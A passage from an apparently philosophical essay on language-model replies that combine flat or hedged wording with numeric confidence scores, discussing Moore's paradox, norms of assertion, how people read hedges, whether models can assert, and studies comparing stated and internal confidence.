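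Another challenge doesn't depend on counting acts. Tarnowski, in *Non‐assertoric Moorean speech acts*, treats speech acts as proposals to update the common ground, which here means what the people in a conversation commonly know. Moorean speech acts are defective because they propose incompatible updates. On this view, splitting the reply into two sentences doesn't obviously help, because "The bridge opened in 1932" and "I don't know that it did" still can't both become common knowledge. Perhaps the contestant's follow-up sounds fine because she withdraws her first proposal and offers a guess in its place. "It's my best guess" makes that replacement explicit, but readers have to infer it from "Confidence: 35%".

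Another defence of the two-field reply is that the asker forced it by demanding one year and a confidence score. Such pressure can excuse a flat guess, and with it the two-field reply. In the game show, the host's demand makes the contestant's guess acceptable. Defenders of strong norms say something similar about a teacher who presses pupils for a guess and so can't fairly challenge them for not knowing. But pressure doesn't excuse the one-sentence reply, since the host's demand doesn't make "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" acceptable.

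That excuse depends on three conditions: the host says openly that the contestant has to guess, the audience hears it, and the contestant has no way to decline. A prompt that reads "Answer the question, then state your confidence" doesn't mention guessing, and the person who reads the answer may never see the prompt. A model can also decline if its prompt allows "I don't know".

A format rarely forces the model to write a flat sentence. A field that accepts only a year rules out both "My best guess is 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1932". A field that accepts sentences normally has room for either. The model would have no choice only if it were instructed to answer in a complete sentence without hedging, and then whoever wrote the instruction would be at fault.

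### Repairing the wording

A simple repair is "My best guess is 1932 (35%)", which conveys both that 1932 is more likely than any other year and that it is probably wrong. Both parts are needed, because "There is a 35% chance that it opened in 1932" is compatible with a 40% chance for some other year, and a speaker who is 90% confident could also say "My best guess is 1932".

The repaired answer should be acceptable under both strong and weak norms. Benton and van Elswyk suggest that defenders of the knowledge norm treat guessing and asserting as different acts, so a guess needn't meet the standard for an assertion. A speaker who says "Jane, I guess, left the party" does nothing wrong as long as she really is guessing. On their view, she also takes less responsibility for the claim, because a speaker's responsibility depends on how strong a position she represents herself as having. They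 concede that this approach could multiply kinds of speech act, perhaps with one for every degree of support. That is a problem for a theory of assertion, but it doesn't affect how to word an answer.

Benton and van Elswyk show that what a hedged sentence is about depends on the question it answers. "Jane probably left the party" is a claim about probability if the question was "Who probably left the party?", and someone could object that it is highly improbable that she left. If the question was "Who left the party?", the same sentence is a cautious claim about Jane, and someone could object that only Jack left. By analogy, "My best guess is 1932" is a cautious claim about the bridge, rather than about the speaker, when the question was when the bridge opened. A person with better records can answer "No, it was 1931", and the speaker can't defend the claim by insisting that 1932 really was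 the best guess.

Other hedges fit 35% less well. "I think it opened in 1932" is acceptable, but readers may take it to mean more than 35% confidence. "Perhaps 1932" leaves out that 1932 is the leading candidate, since "perhaps" also applies to 1931. "Probably 1932 (35%)" will look like a mistake to the many readers who take "probably" to mean "more likely than not". The word doesn't always mean that. Mandelkern and Dorst note that "Probably Joe" is a natural answer about a five-way election in which Joe has a 45% chance and his nearest rival 25%.

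The repair matters most when the person asking is about to act on the answer. Mandelkern and Dorst consider someone who really needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open. A speaker who isn't sure shouldn't say "It's open", but she can say "I think it's open", because the listener needs to know whether she knows. Similarly, someone about to engrave the bridge's opening year on a plaque would be helped more by a longer answer, such as "Most likely 1932 (35%), otherwise 1931 (25%) or 1930 (20%)".

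Designers can make the same repair in a two-field format by changing the labels to "Best guess: 1932" and "Probability that this is right: 35%". The reply then no longer flatly states that the bridge opened in 1932. "Best guess" would suggest too much doubt about an answer with a 95% chance of being right, so an application whose scores vary widely should use that label only for answers with low scores.

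## Is a hedged answer with a high number also incoherent?

A hedged answer with a high number usually isn't incoherent. "It may have opened in 1932, but I'm not sure. Confidence: 95%" is a strange reply, but all of its parts can be true. A year with a 95% chance of being right may be right, and a speaker who allows a 5% chance of error isn't completely sure. The problem is that the wording sounds much less than 95% confident, so a reader who relies on it will trust the answer too little.

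### What the words allow

Most hedges set a minimum level of confidence. "It may have opened in 1932" requires only that 1932 is a real possibility, so it is true at both 10% and 95%. "I think" and "probably" require more confidence, and a flat "It opened in 1932" requires the most, at least on the view that assertion requires knowledge or certainty. A high number therefore meets a hedge's low minimum, but 35% in a flat-low answer is far below what the flat sentence requires on that view, which is why the flat-low answer sounds more like Moore's sentence.

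Other expressions set a maximum on the probability. "It is unlikely that the bridge opened in 1932" rules out a 95% chance that it did. "I'm not sure" rules out only complete certainty if it means "not completely sure", but people generally use it for more doubt than that. Someone who was 95% confident would be more likely to say "I'm fairly sure". So "not sure" fits a 95% figure less well than "may" does, and the reply would be better without it.

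All this assumes that the 95% is the chance that 1932 is right. As with Qwen3-4B's scores for the hidden-stamp stories, it could instead be confidence in the hedged statement itself. Given the example's percentages, a model could properly be 95% confident that 1932 is possible. Even "It is unlikely that the bridge opened in 1932. Confidence: 95%" makes sense on this reading.

People confuse these two things outside AI as well. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, recall the alarm in 2015 when the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a Group 1 carcinogen. The announcement did not make clear that the classification concerned whether processed meat can cause cancer, not how much it raises the risk. Labelling the number in an AI reply "Probability that this is right" avoids the confusion.

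### How "I think" suggests doubt

"I think it opened in 1932" doesn't say that the speaker lacks knowledge, since people also think the things they know. Listeners infer it, roughly as follows:

1. The speaker said "I think it opened in 1932".
2. She could have said "I know it opened in 1932", which is just as short and more informative.
3. A helpful speaker who knew the year would probably have said so.
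4. So she probably doesn't know it.

Similarly, a listener who hears "may" concludes that the speaker is much less than 95% confident, because a speaker that confident could have said "almost certainly".

A hedge suggests that the speaker doesn't know, but she can cancel that suggestion. She can say "I think the talk was about population ethics" and add that in fact she knows it was. No further remark can make "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" acceptable, because the speaker has openly denied the belief. The high number in a hedged answer can therefore cancel what "may" suggests, but a low number after a flat assertion has to cancel something stronger than a suggestion, at least if assertion requires knowledge.

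Benton and van Elswyk find it odd, though, to hedge and then claim knowledge, because a speaker who knew would have had no reason to hedge. "It may have opened in 1932. Confidence: 95%" is odd for the same reason. But "I think it opened in 1932. Confidence: 95%" largely avoids the problem. A person can be 95% confident without knowing, so the number doesn't have to cancel the hedge's suggestion that the speaker doesn't know.

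### Is the flat sentence stronger?

Philosophers disagree about whether "It opened in 1932" is a stronger claim than "I think it opened in 1932". Mandelkern and Dorst, who hold that assertion requires no more than belief, explain why the two sound different by what "think" suggests. "I think John will bring Indian" suggests that the speaker doesn't know, so "How do you know?" is an odd reply. The same reply is natural after "John will bring Indian", which suggests nothing about whether the speaker knows, because on standard theories listeners don't compare a plain sentence with a longer one that begins "I know".

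Defenders of strong norms object that listeners do compare the hedged sentence with the shorter, plain one. If the plain sentence claimed no more than the hedged one, they argue, speakers would have no reason to add "I think". In their view, the plain sentence signals knowledge and "I think" removes that signal. Mandelkern and Dorst can reply that, on their account, speakers add "I think" to tell the listener that they don't know, which the plain sentence leaves open.

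A small change of wording makes that reply less convincing. In *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle consider "The talk was about population ethics, or, at least, so I think". Here "at least" cancels the suggestion that the speaker doesn't know, just as "at least seven people came" leaves open whether more did. She doesn't say whether she knows, but she still seems to claim less than if she had dropped the hedge. They conclude that hedging weakens a statement in two ways. It suggests that the speaker doesn't know, and it commits her only to thinking the statement is true, where a flat assertion would commit her to knowing it.

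If that is right, belief must have a lower standard than assertion. If nobody should believe anything she doesn't know, a speaker who said "I believe" would still be committing herself to knowledge, and the phrase couldn't weaken her claim. "I know" does behave like this, which is why "The talk was about population ethics, I know" is usually awkward. The argument also counts against Mandelkern and Dorst, who give belief and assertion the same low standard. The argument depends on hearing the "at least" sentence as weaker than the flat one, which seems right but is a delicate judgement.

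On either account in the dispute, a speaker can say "I think it opened in 1932" and be 95% confident without contradicting herself.

### Lauer's puzzle about "I believe"

A speaker who says "I believe it is raining" commits herself only partly to rain. Full commitment would keep the phrase from working as a hedge, but without any commitment, "It is not raining, but I believe it is" wouldn't sound contradictory.

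Lauer's answer, that it commits her less firmly than a flat assertion does, rests on ranking theory, developed by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

In ranking theory, every possible situation gets a whole number for how implausible it is, and the most plausible situations get 0. The strength of a belief is the rank of the most plausible situation in which the belief is false. Suppose a speaker ranks the bridge's possible opening years like this:

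- 1932 has rank 0;
- 1931 has rank 2;
- every other year has rank 3.

If "1932" is wrong, the bridge most plausibly opened in 1931, so she believes 1932 with strength 2. "Not 1932" is wrong only if the bridge did open in 1932, so she believes the denial with strength 0. A claim and its denial can't both have a strength above 0, because one of them is false in the most plausible situation.

Suppose that "I believe" requires a strength of at least 1 and a flat assertion requires at least 3. This speaker can say "I believe it opened in 1932" but can't yet say "It opened in 1932". If she then finds a record that makes 1931 much less plausible, raising its rank to 4, the most plausible alternatives to 1932 have rank 3. Her belief in 1932 then has strength 3, which is enough for the flat assertion.

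Both versions of Moore's sentence fail on this scheme, if we assume that a speaker who says she believes something is committed to having that belief:

- "It did not open in 1932, but I believe it did" requires strength 3 for the denial and strength 1 for the claim. They can't both be above 0.
- "It opened in 1932, but I don't believe it did" requires strength 3 for the claim. That is more than enough for belief, so it conflicts with the second half.

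Hedging still works because "I believe" requires only strength 1. A speaker whose belief has strength 3 also meets that requirement, so she can say "I believe" without saying anything false. In Lauer's example, someone says that he believes the president should be impeached, then adds that he is absolutely certain. On this account, "I believe it opened in 1932. Confidence: 95%" is consistent, because "I believe" sets only a minimum and the number can be well above it. Ranks don't convert into percentages, so the theory doesn't determine whether 95% would be enough for the flat sentence.

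Some philosophers propose a simpler solution, that "believe" means only partial confidence when people use it to hedge. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle reply that if Anna says "The talk was about population ethics, I believe", we can later list this among the things she believes, and nobody would think we had changed the meaning of the word. Lauer's account has the advantage of needing only one meaning.

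### What numbers people attach to hedges

A hedge and a number can be consistent but still far apart. The ranges below come from the table of hedges that Eikema and colleagues used in training, which they based on a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues of how people match expressions of probability with numbers. The last column gives the smallest distance between each range and 95%.

| Expression | Range | Distance from 95% |
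|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–30% | 65 points |
| Somewhat doubtful | 30–40% | 55 points |
| Possible | 40–55% | 40 points |
| Likely | 55–70% | 25 points |
| Quite likely | 70–80% | 15 points |
| Very likely | 80–90% | 5 points |
| Certain | 90–100% | None |

"Unlikely, 95%" is incoherent if both parts refer to the year, because something unlikely can't have a 95% chance of being true. "Possible, 95%" is consistent but badly misleading. The word in "Likely, 95%" understates the number without seriously misleading anyone, and "Very likely 1932 (95%)" would be a good fix for the original reply.

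Eikema and colleagues needed exactly one expression for every level of confidence, so their ranges meet without overlapping. Readers vary more in practice, as the 20-point differences between Tao and colleagues' raters suggest. Those raters gave a sentence with "might have been" an average of 55, which is at the top of Eikema and colleagues' range for "possible".

"I think" isn't in the table, and no single range would fit it well. In Mandelkern and Dorst's lottery examples, it applies to both Claire's 25% chance of winning and Miriam's near-certain loss, so "I think it opened in 1932. Confidence: 95%" hardly clashes. An average rating can obscure such a wide range. A similar phrase, "I would say", averaged 62, so a check with a 30-point cutoff would flag it beside 95%, even though few readers would notice anything wrong.

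### Doubt about the number itself

"I'm not sure" might also mean that the model isn't sure of the 95%. Two forecasters can each put the chance of a flood at 95%, one after studying 50 similar cases and the other after studying 950. The first has good reason to add that she isn't sure of her figure, because the 95% alone doesn't show readers how much evidence it's based on.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested whether language models can express both how likely an event is and how certain that estimate is. They made up forecasts that varied in the event's likelihood and in how much data the estimate seemed to rest on, with ten levels of each, for 100 combinations. For each forecast, they gave the model 100 sampled probabilities and asked it to choose from two lists of seven phrases. One list described likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and the other described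 certainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The forecasts covered six subjects, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations. The researchers repeated every test ten times at each of ten settings for the randomness of the model's output.

The nine models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same forecast again, but their phrases often didn't follow the numbers. They did substantially worse at describing uncertainty than at describing likelihood. Changing the subject alone could also affect how well they did. When the researchers supplied the two underlying figures instead of having the models work them out from the samples, the subject mattered less, but the phrases still didn't follow the numbers properly. The researchers suggest the difficulty is in choosing the words.

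Their calibration score depends on the order of a model's phrases. A model loses points if it uses "likely" for a lower probability and "unlikely" for a higher one, or if it leaves some phrases unused. It loses nothing for using a stronger word than people would for every probability, as long as the order is right. So the poor scores don't show how far the models' words are from the ranges in the table above. Most of the models were also small, GPT-5.4 was the only large commercial one, and all of them described another system's forecast instead of their own confidence.

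A reader who sees "I'm not sure" beside 95% shouldn't assume that the hedge reflects thin evidence. Asking again may not clear this up, because a model can produce the same unsuitable phrase every time.

### Hedges that don't express doubt

People also hedge to be polite. van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle quote an online commenter who corrects someone by writing "Kelly Osbourne is British, I believe" and then agrees with the other person's point. They use it as an ordinary example of hedging, but the commenter may have had no doubt and only wanted to soften the correction. If a model has picked up this habit, "I believe it opened in 1932. Confidence: 95%" could be a courteous way to correct a user who had said 1931. The number would then help the user see that the hedge was politeness rather than doubt.

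Some hedges mainly give a source. Van Elswyk writes in *Hedging in discourse* that a hedge can signal the position of someone other than the speaker. A model that answers "The bridge reportedly opened in 1932. Confidence: 95%" attributes the year to someone else's report and rates it as very likely to be correct.

Hedges can also limit blame. A company might want its model to write "This may be a side effect" about a drug, however confident the model is, so that nobody can say it gave a diagnosis. Benton and van Elswyk hold that a hedge reduces a speaker's responsibility by representing her as in a weaker position. If so, adding "95%" restores that responsibility, and she should have to answer for the figure. An adviser who writes both "may" and "95%" to avoid blame and still be believed is trying to get the benefit of the number without the responsibility for it.

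Some evidence suggests that models' wording depends on more than probability. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, which found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Cautious wording may therefore reflect the subject or the user's tone rather than extra doubt about the answer, though the finding doesn't show that the models were being polite or that their developers feared lawsuits.

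### What each mixture costs the reader

Suppose first that the stated numbers are accurate. Of 100 flat answers at 35%, 65 are wrong, and a reader who relies on the wording rather than the number believes them all. Of 100 hedged answers at 95%, only 5 are wrong, but the same reader either checks all 100 or ignores 95 correct answers. So flat answers with low numbers lead to mistakes, while hedged answers with high numbers mostly waste time. For someone about to engrave a plaque, a mistake is much worse than an unnecessary check. For someone who is merely curious about the bridge, the unnecessary check may be worse, though it is only a small nuisance.

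Hedged-high answers can be just as harmful as flat-low ones if their numbers are inaccurate. If 1932 has only a 35% chance of being right, a reader who goes by a stated 95% will believe the wrong year 65 times in 100, as often as a reader who goes by the words of an accurate flat-low answer. Inaccurate numbers are a realistic worry. In a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues, cited by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues, models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were.

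The harm also depends on which part of the reply is kept. If an application shows the sentence and drops the number, a flat-low answer becomes an unqualified claim that is probably false, while a hedged-high answer is merely overcautious. If a program instead saves the year and the number in a spreadsheet and drops the sentence, the flat-low answer becomes "1932, 35%", which is harmless. The hedged-high answer becomes "1932, 95%", which leaves out the only warning if the hedge was the accurate part.

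## Can a rule of assertion apply to a language model?

Philosophers disagree about whether language models can assert anything. If they can't, a rule of assertion doesn't apply to them, but "The bridge opened in 1932" is still a poor answer at 35% confidence, because the flat sentence conveys more certainty than the evidence supports. In that case there is no speaker to blame, so the answer is a product defect, and the people who trained the model or designed the application are responsible for it.

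Moore's explanation assumes that a speaker who asserts something implies that they believe it. If a model has no beliefs, and readers know this, "The bridge opened in 1932" doesn't imply any state of mind that a low stated confidence could contradict. Any fault in the reply must then have another source, such as the sentence's function, its effect on the reader or the lack of anyone who takes responsibility for it.

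### Can a model assert anything?

In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) give three reasons to think that chatbots can assert. First, chatbots are useful largely because they are informative, and developers tune them for this. Second, people complain when a chatbot presents a falsehood as fact but not when it invents things for a story, so they already seem to distinguish its assertions from its fiction. Third, chatbots, unlike talking clocks, can explain, defend and withdraw their claims.

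The case against applying a rule of assertion to a language model starts from the fact that asserting something takes more than producing a well-formed sentence. If ants happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would assert nothing, because they neither understand the sentence nor intend to say anything. Many accounts also require that the speaker be capable of belief, though not that they believe every assertion they make, since liars assert things they don't believe.

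Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, use requirements that don't mention belief. An asserter's outputs must have the function of describing the world, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text has no descriptive function. A model that developers have also tuned for correctness, or for staying close to its sources, may have one, but Butlin and Viebahn argue that nobody can sanction it. Williams and Bayne report that sanctioning, in this sense, has three conditions:

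- listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility;
- the speaker is sensitive to their doing so;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can track a chatbot's record, and human ratings during training affect its later replies. But there is little reason to think that a current chatbot is conscious or cares about anything, so losing credibility doesn't seem to be bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn draw a comparison with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses. The presses lead to corrections, but they are not sanctions.

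On this account, no current model breaks a rule of assertion by answering "1932" with 35% confidence. The answer can still be defective, because it is meant to describe the bridge correctly and probably doesn't. The developer is responsible for that defect, as a manufacturer is for a thermometer that reads five degrees too high. Putting an accurate "35%" beside the year makes the defect much less serious.

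Butlin and Viebahn also consider people who use a model to make assertions on their own behalf. If a tourist office publishes "The bridge opened in 1932" under its own name, after its software returned the year with 35% confidence, the office has made the assertion and is subject to the ordinary rules. Such a person is harder to find behind a general chatbot. In an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, a father who sends his young daughter to buy flour is responsible for what she says in the shop, but nobody at an AI company decided to tell a user anything about this bridge.

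Williams and Bayne prefer an intermediate category, which they call proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something like asserting, though she may not fully understand the word or the rules of conversation. They think chatbots do this too, with a different mixture of abilities. Part of their evidence is that researchers have found internal states in some models that track whether a statement is true, and have made the models treat false statements as true by changing those states. On this view, a flat-low answer calls for correction more than blame, much as a parent corrects a child who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur. That seems sensible, but it doesn't determine how much confidence a proto-assertion needs, or whether 35% is too little.

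Others deny that the reply is speech at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025) that the text has no literal meaning, so there would be no Moorean sentence to criticise. Mallory treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), so the flat-low answer would break a rule only within the pretence. But someone who relies on the answer and engraves the wrong year on a plaque loses real money, so both views still need another way to criticise the answer.

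### Recognising a rule and being accountable to it

A system might follow a rule without being accountable for breaking it. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes responding to norms, which means adjusting and repairing what one says, from owning them, which means treating one's claims as commitments. He thinks models respond to norms well enough to take part in conversation but don't own them.

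*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how well models recognise the norm behind Moore's paradox. It tested 12 models, mostly open ones, by asking whether it made sense for a woman called Robin to say sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than harmless ones ending "but that's okay" and more often than contradictions ending "but it isn't". People rank such sentences in the same order. Rewording the second half made little difference for most models.

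In the next version of the test, a teacher asks Robin to read a line from a worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which is fine because reading a sentence aloud doesn't imply believing it. The models' acceptance of her comment rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned step by step and by 40 when they didn't. For the harmless sentence, acceptance rose by only 6 and 15 points. So most of the models responded to whether Robin was asserting the sentence or just reading it.

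Zheng and colleagues doubt that the models reached their answers by thinking about Robin. When asked what she would say if she had good evidence that the gate was closed but believed it was open, most models ruled out the Moorean sentence. But when given that sentence and asked what situation she might be in, many of the same models included this one among the possibilities. The models' written reasoning also often referred to the paradox, and for two of the four model families, more than 89% of it mentioned Moore by name. The researchers conclude that the models have learned a fact about certain sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

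As evidence about the bridge reply, the study shows only that a model can recognise the problem in someone else's sentence. It didn't test whether models avoid such sentences in their own answers, and none of the test sentences contained a percentage.

Accountability is a separate matter. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr describes a digital assistant that tells a user in Amsterdam that a film starts at 8 pm, but that is the time in Hong Kong. A person who makes a false statement owes an apology or an excuse to the particular person she told. Löhr argues that treating the assistant as its owner's mouthpiece doesn't explain who owes one here. Users naturally hold the assistant itself responsible, though it doesn't seem capable of responsibility. So either chatbots don't really speak, or we need a broader idea of responsibility, which Löhr prefers.

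On Löhr's view, a wrong flat answer of "1932" would be the model's own failure towards the person who asked. The stated confidence of 35% presumably reduces what the model owes her, because it warned her not to rely on the year. Broadening responsibility in this way might make sense of the conversation, but the model can't pay for a new plaque if the year is wrong.

### Learning from a speaker without intentions

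Perhaps it doesn't matter whether the model's reply is really an assertion, as long as people can learn from it in the same way. In Freiman and Miller's example, airport passengers learn that a flight is delayed whether an employee or a computer announces it, and the message has the same function either way. Even if a computer has no intentions, accurate information may cause its sentence reliably enough for passengers to gain knowledge from it. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, calls such an output a quasi-assertion, and grants his opponents the idea in order to argue against it.

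If quasi-assertions work like this, a flat-low answer is faulty because it is unreliable. Someone who gets the year from a process that is right 35% of the time doesn't know when the bridge opened, even if 1932 is correct. But if the stated confidence is accurate, she can know how likely 1932 is to be right. Both points hold even though the model lacks intentions. Developers are at fault if the process is less reliable than they claim, and so are application makers who omit the number.

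Almotahari thinks that people pass on knowledge differently when conversation goes well. A cooperative speaker takes account of what her listener wants to find out and tries to get it right for him, an attitude that he calls discursive respect. His argument that models lack it is unusual:

- In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, a person who receives such respect owes it in return.
- Walking away while somebody is in the middle of a sentence is therefore rude.
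- Closing the browser tab while a chatbot is replying isn't rude, because we owe it nothing.
- So the chatbot can't have had discursive respect for us.

He concludes that present models can't assert, because assertion requires the ability to cooperate in this way. They may pass on knowledge as animal signals or reliable clocks do.

Even if we owe a chatbot nothing, it may not follow that the chatbot lacks respect for its users. Almotahari suggests that we owe people discursive respect partly because disrespect can harm them. If so, a system might reliably take account of a user's goals and still be owed nothing, because nothing can harm it. He could reply that such a system has only part of what makes human respect important. But someone asking about a bridge may need only that part.

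If he is right, a flat answer with low stated confidence is like a clock that shows a definite time with a warning light on. The answer isn't disrespectful, and whether it is faulty depends on whether people can see and understand the warning.

### Judging the sentence without a mind behind it

People call a printed timetable misleading without supposing that it has beliefs. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, proposes judging models' outputs in much the same way. Users treat "Your package arrives Tuesday" as a claim to knowledge, so the claim is unjustified if the model has no access to tracking data, whatever goes on inside the model.

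One of DeVilling's examples is close to the bridge case. A model that is 60% confident answers a question about the steam engine without hedging: "Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712". He also imagines a model that gives 50 answers at 70% confidence and gets 35 right. Its confidence levels are perfectly calibrated, but if every answer reads "The answer is X", users who go by the wording will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling would like flat statements only above 90% confidence, a qualification between 60% and 80%, and an open admission such as "I'm not confident about this answer" below 60%.

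By this standard, stating the sentence about the bridge flatly at 35% confidence is a fault in communication, even if the number is exactly right. DeVilling blames reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human ratings, for rewarding confident answers over justified ones. He proposes that raters penalise unjustified claims and reward appropriate doubt.

His examples apply better to a reply that hides its confidence figure than to one that shows it. He describes the language in the calibrated case as deceptive, but "The bridge opened in 1932. Confidence: 35%" deceives hardly anyone who reads to the end. The charge applies mainly when an interface shows only the sentence, and then the interface's designer shares the blame with whoever trained the model. When the figure is visible, the sentence is still badly worded, and the reader has to correct it for herself.

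### Requiring a certificate

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes subjects, such as health, legal status and public debate. A machine may flatly assert or deny something only if it can present a certificate, a record of its grounds that an auditor can check and the public can challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined". The rule doesn't depend on whether models can assert. Jülich applies it to machines because journalists and experts usually have to answer for their statements afterwards, while a machine's verdict may reach the public with nobody clearly answerable for it.

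In his main example, a citizen asks a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary took part in serious corruption over oil leases. The declared standard requires, among other things, a benefit worth at least $500,000, given in exchange for favourable terms. Early records put the benefit's value between $300,000 and $800,000, and no official finding links it to the leases, so the chatbot must answer "Undetermined". Later, new records narrow the range to $760,000 to $840,000, and a congressional committee finds that the payments bought favourable terms. With the other conditions also met, the chatbot may assert that the secretary's conduct was corrupt. A citizen can accept all of this and still ask why the threshold is $500,000, and the institutions that set the threshold have to answer.

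A flat-low answer on such a subject breaks Jülich's rule because a confidence score alone doesn't show grounds that anyone can challenge. "The secretary was corrupt. Confidence: 95%" would break it for the same reason. Hedging doesn't help either, because "It is likely that he was corrupt" can still work as a verdict. Jülich's rule therefore differs from DeVilling's standard, which a suitable hedge would satisfy. The fault is a failure of public accountability, and whoever deploys a system that issues verdicts without a certificate is responsible for it.

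Jülich also argues that an interface can't guarantee a certified yes or no in every case unless some procedure settles every case. Without such a procedure, a form that allows only "yes" or "no" will force some unsupported verdicts, much as the bridge prompt with room for one year forces a guess.

The opening year of a bridge isn't normally a high-stakes subject, so his rule doesn't apply to a casual question about it. If the year decided who was liable for a collapse, the model would have to show a record of the opening or answer "Undetermined". That answer would withhold the useful information that 1932 is the most likely year. Such caution seems right when the question is a person's guilt, but the percentages would be more useful to an investigator looking for the bridge's records.

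### "As an AI, I have no beliefs"

Suppose the model replies, "The bridge opened in 1932, but as an AI I have no beliefs". If it has no beliefs, it doesn't believe that the bridge opened in 1932, so the reply has the same form as Moore's omissive sentence. There seems to be no published discussion of this reply, so an analysis has to start from related cases.

The reply sounds stilted but not really absurd, probably because the disclaimer has nothing to do with the bridge. When a person says she doesn't believe the bridge opened in 1932, she suggests that the year is in doubt. A system with no beliefs also doesn't believe that Paris is in France, so its lack of belief is no reason to doubt the year. "I am only 35% confident" and "I have no way of checking that" do give reasons to doubt it.

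Jennifer Lackey's norm explains this difference, because it lets a speaker assert something she doesn't believe, as long as it would be reasonable for her to believe it. To apply the norm to a system that can't believe anything, we would have to ask what someone with the same evidence could reasonably believe. A model with a good record of the opening could then properly say "1932" and disclaim belief. At 35% confidence, its evidence is too weak to support saying "1932", with or without the disclaimer.

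The disclaimer itself has a more serious problem. On John Williams's account of Moore's paradox, a hearer who takes "I have no beliefs" to be sincere has to conclude that the speaker believes he has none, which is impossible. The disclaimer would then defeat itself even without any mention of a bridge. Users don't seem to find it absurd, so perhaps they hear it as a notice from the manufacturer written in the first person, though this is a guess. HERA's *NIHAI*, a European research project, is comparing the norms of assertion for chatbots and people, but lists that work as in preparation.

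The reply doesn't show that something incapable of belief can assert. If models can't assert, their sentences are like the line Robin reads from her worksheet, and they imply no belief for the disclaimer to deny. If models can assert but can't believe, the reply may be a good assertion. If they do have beliefs, the disclaimer is false, as is the philosopher's report, after talking to his therapist, that he doesn't believe his parents love him. Schwitzgebel defends a "superficialist" view of belief, on which surface patterns matter more than hidden structure, and a model might fit enough of those patterns to count at least partly as a believer. Training could lead a model to write "I have no beliefs" in any of these cases, so the sentence is very weak evidence about which case is the actual one.

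## Which part of a mixed answer is the model's real report?

No part of a mixed answer is the model's real report in every sense. A reader who wants to know when the bridge opened should trust the part that has most closely matched the model's accuracy on similar questions, which differs from model to model. Without such a record, a low stated confidence is a better guide than the flat sentence it accompanies, and a high stated confidence with hedged wording is a reason to check the year.

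In "The bridge opened in 1932. Confidence: 35%", the 35% applies to 1932, so both parts concern the same year. But the flat sentence suggests much more confidence in that year than the number does.

### Four tests

"Real report" can mean several things, and each meaning has its own test:

- The internal-confidence test favours the part that matches the model's token probabilities or the agreement among its samples.
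- The accuracy test favours the part that better predicts whether the answer is correct.
- The behaviour test favours the part that fits what the model does when somebody challenges the answer or allows it to decline.
- The question test favours the part that answers what the person asked.

With a careful human witness the four usually agree, so nobody has to choose between them. With a model they can come apart. Here are some invented findings about the two-field reply, which could all be true together:

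| Test | Finding | Part it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Internal confidence | The model names 1932 in 90 of 100 samples | The flat wording |
| Accuracy | Of 200 similar replies with a number near 35%, 70 were right | The 35% |
| Behaviour | The model keeps 1932 when a user asks it to think again | The flat wording |
| Question | The prompt asked for a year and for the chance that it is right | The 35%, as the report of confidence |

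A number can pass the accuracy test without being a report of the model's state. Suppose a model writes 35% after every answer about an obscure bridge, and about a third of those answers are right. The figure is accurate on average, but the model would write it whether it answered 1932 in every sample or in one sample out of ten.

The question test can be applied by reading the prompt, without an experiment. If the instruction is to give a confidence score, the score is the requested report of confidence, and the flat sentence is just how the model gave the year. If the instruction is to hedge when unsure, with no mention of numbers, the wording is the requested report. But the requested report can still be worthless, so the other tests need evidence.

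### Do stated numbers match internal confidence?

Models' stated confidence matched their internal confidence only weakly in the largest comparison, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In eight classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, each model chose from fixed options and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model gave the chosen option. In two question-answering tasks without fixed options, they drew five answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and compared the ratings with how spread out the answers were across these groups.

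For the classification tasks, they separately measured association (whether the ratings rise and fall with the internal probability), magnitude agreement (how close the two are) and calibration (whether the ratings match the share of correct answers). Suppose a model's internal probabilities for three answers are 35%, 60% and 90%, and it states 80%, 85% and 95%. The association is strong because the order is right, but magnitude agreement is poor because the lowest rating is 45 points above the internal probability.

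On individual questions, the average correlation between rating and internal probability was only 0.135. It rose to 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues first averaged both measures over each combination of task, model and prompt. So a model that is more confident internally on one task than another may also state higher numbers there, but its number for a single question shows very little about its internal confidence in that answer.

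Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, did not fix this. Tuned models had a slightly higher correlation on individual questions than untuned ones (0.17 against 0.12, a difference that could be chance), but their ratings were further from their internal probabilities, and their calibration error was higher (0.29 against 0.19). Their internal probabilities also tended to be near 1 and their ratings near the top of the scale, which leaves little variation in either to correlate.

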